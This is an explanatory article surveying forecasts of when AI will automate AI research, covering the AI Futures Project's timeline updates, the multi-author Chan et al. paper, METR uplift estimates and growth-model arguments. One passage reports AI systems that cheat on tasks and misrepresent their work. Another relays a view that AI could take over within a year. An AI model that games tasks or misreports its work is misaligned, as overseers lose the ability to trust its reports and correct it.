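When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, it also gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI will presumably judge for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did with the intern.

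The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. This would require AI to take over work that people still do. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

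Both companies gain if investors believe these dates, and both employ people who can see unpublished results. Their record is mixed. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated this only about 6% likely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

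The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superhuman. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later because they thought long delays were possible.

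The group's forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would help before then. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

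An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project shows how such a date is calculated. Its simplest method assumes that the excess of the uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

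The projected date depends heavily on the inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. A starting uplift of 1.2, near the top of METR's trial results, gives May 2029. Both the starting point and the trend are uncertain because people judge their own uplift poorly.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all consider it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

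METR's report on Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, was the biggest single reason for the change. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
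| Recent trend in research taste, the judgement of which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The similar dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. An error in METR's estimate would also affect several of the methods at once. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, which would be much less surprising.

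Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They advocate such a slowdown, which gives them a reason to stress how little time may be left, but they had previously moved their forecasts later when the evidence supported it.

Others who take the risk seriously are less sure about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report and that small changes in an exponential trend can shift the predicted date considerably. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within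 six to twelve months and wants development to pause.

### A joint paper by academics and company researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors with quite different positions, including the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, Eth and Davidson. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider an intelligence explosion possible enough to justify urgent preparation, but do not predict one.

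Some of the authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, but the paper recommends mandatory reporting, outside audits and possible limits on automated research, which would constrain those companies. Several of the other authors have long warned about advanced AI or argued that an explosion is plausible. The author list shows that the concern is widespread among people with different interests, but it does not measure opinion across the field.

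Chan and colleagues report that "tentative extrapolations" put the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. This relies on METR's time horizon continuing to double about every three months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, different doubling times give these results:

| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028 | Months of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7,700 hours | 46 |
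| 4 months | 1,500 hours | 9 |
| 7 months, the earlier trend | 190 hours | 1 |

The date would still hold if there were a modest slowdown, though not if the earlier trend returned. But the model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

### Does success on tasks carry over to research?

Those who expect rapid automation see AI research as unusually well suited to it. Chan and colleagues note that the work is mostly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. AI may even be able to match human judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, preliminary results from P-Zero Research indicated that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, although this was on tasks with verifiable answers, where AI does best.

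Sceptics doubt that being able to do such tasks means AI can do the whole job. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, told The Guardian that people had been pushing their forecasts back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays his view that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills that work in the complexity of the real world. He also expects the world's "enormous inertia" to delay complete societal change. Inertia is a stronger argument against rapid change in hospitals and factories than against faster research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools at once.

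The shadow evaluations support the sceptics on open-ended work, because the agents wrote competent code but drew bad conclusions. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge this weakness, citing systems that cheat, misrepresent their work, or fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks such poor reliability could slow the growth in uplift. Partly for such reasons, he lowered the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

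The different milestones explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than surpassing professionals in every desk job, but anyone who expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, followed by a rapid acceleration, would be unlikely to expect AGI to take another two decades. The median LEAP expert must doubt that automation will come so soon, that it will speed up progress so much, or both.

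### How much does computing power limit experiments?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level and needed no more computing power to run than current systems. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the 500,000 tokens that a model used in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

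Such a workforce would still have to share the chips available for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this limit is mixed, because nobody knows how informative small experiments will remain as models grow. Both groups in METR's pilot thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly. They thought improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

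The LEAP panel forecasts that data centres will grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or 17% a year, which fits its expectation of slower AI progress. Computing power for AI can grow faster than that, because chips become more efficient and AI can take a larger share of the electricity. But if experiments are the bottleneck, this forecast gives little reason to expect that bottleneck to go away.

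Data could be a separate limit. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI agents can create some of their own data by testing changes to code, but progress in a field like biology may have to wait for laboratory results. Lifland's August forecast was later than the one his model produced, partly because the model did not include data as a separate limit.

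### How fast do ideas become harder to find?

In the growth models, AI progress accelerates after full automation if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI.

Using the averages of these estimates, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that neither computing power nor data limits progress.

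The calculation also uses a value of 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research effort, so doubling the number of researchers would raise the growth rate by a factor of 2.6, despite any duplicated work. Keeping *r* at 1.39 but choosing a lower λ slows the acceleration considerably:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
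| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

People who agree that *r* is well above 1 can therefore still disagree about whether society would have one year or almost four to adjust.

The estimates of *r* rest partly on publication records, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in each area. Chan and colleagues accept that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that past growth in computing power may have made *r* look too high.

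Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises a different objection to the most explosive forecasts. It shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI took three months, and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability would rise 1,024-fold in a year. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability would still be finite on every later date.

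Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, so Ord's point matters in practice. Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far that can go. Ord's argument is compatible with very rapid change, because progress can become ten times as fast without its speed approaching infinity.
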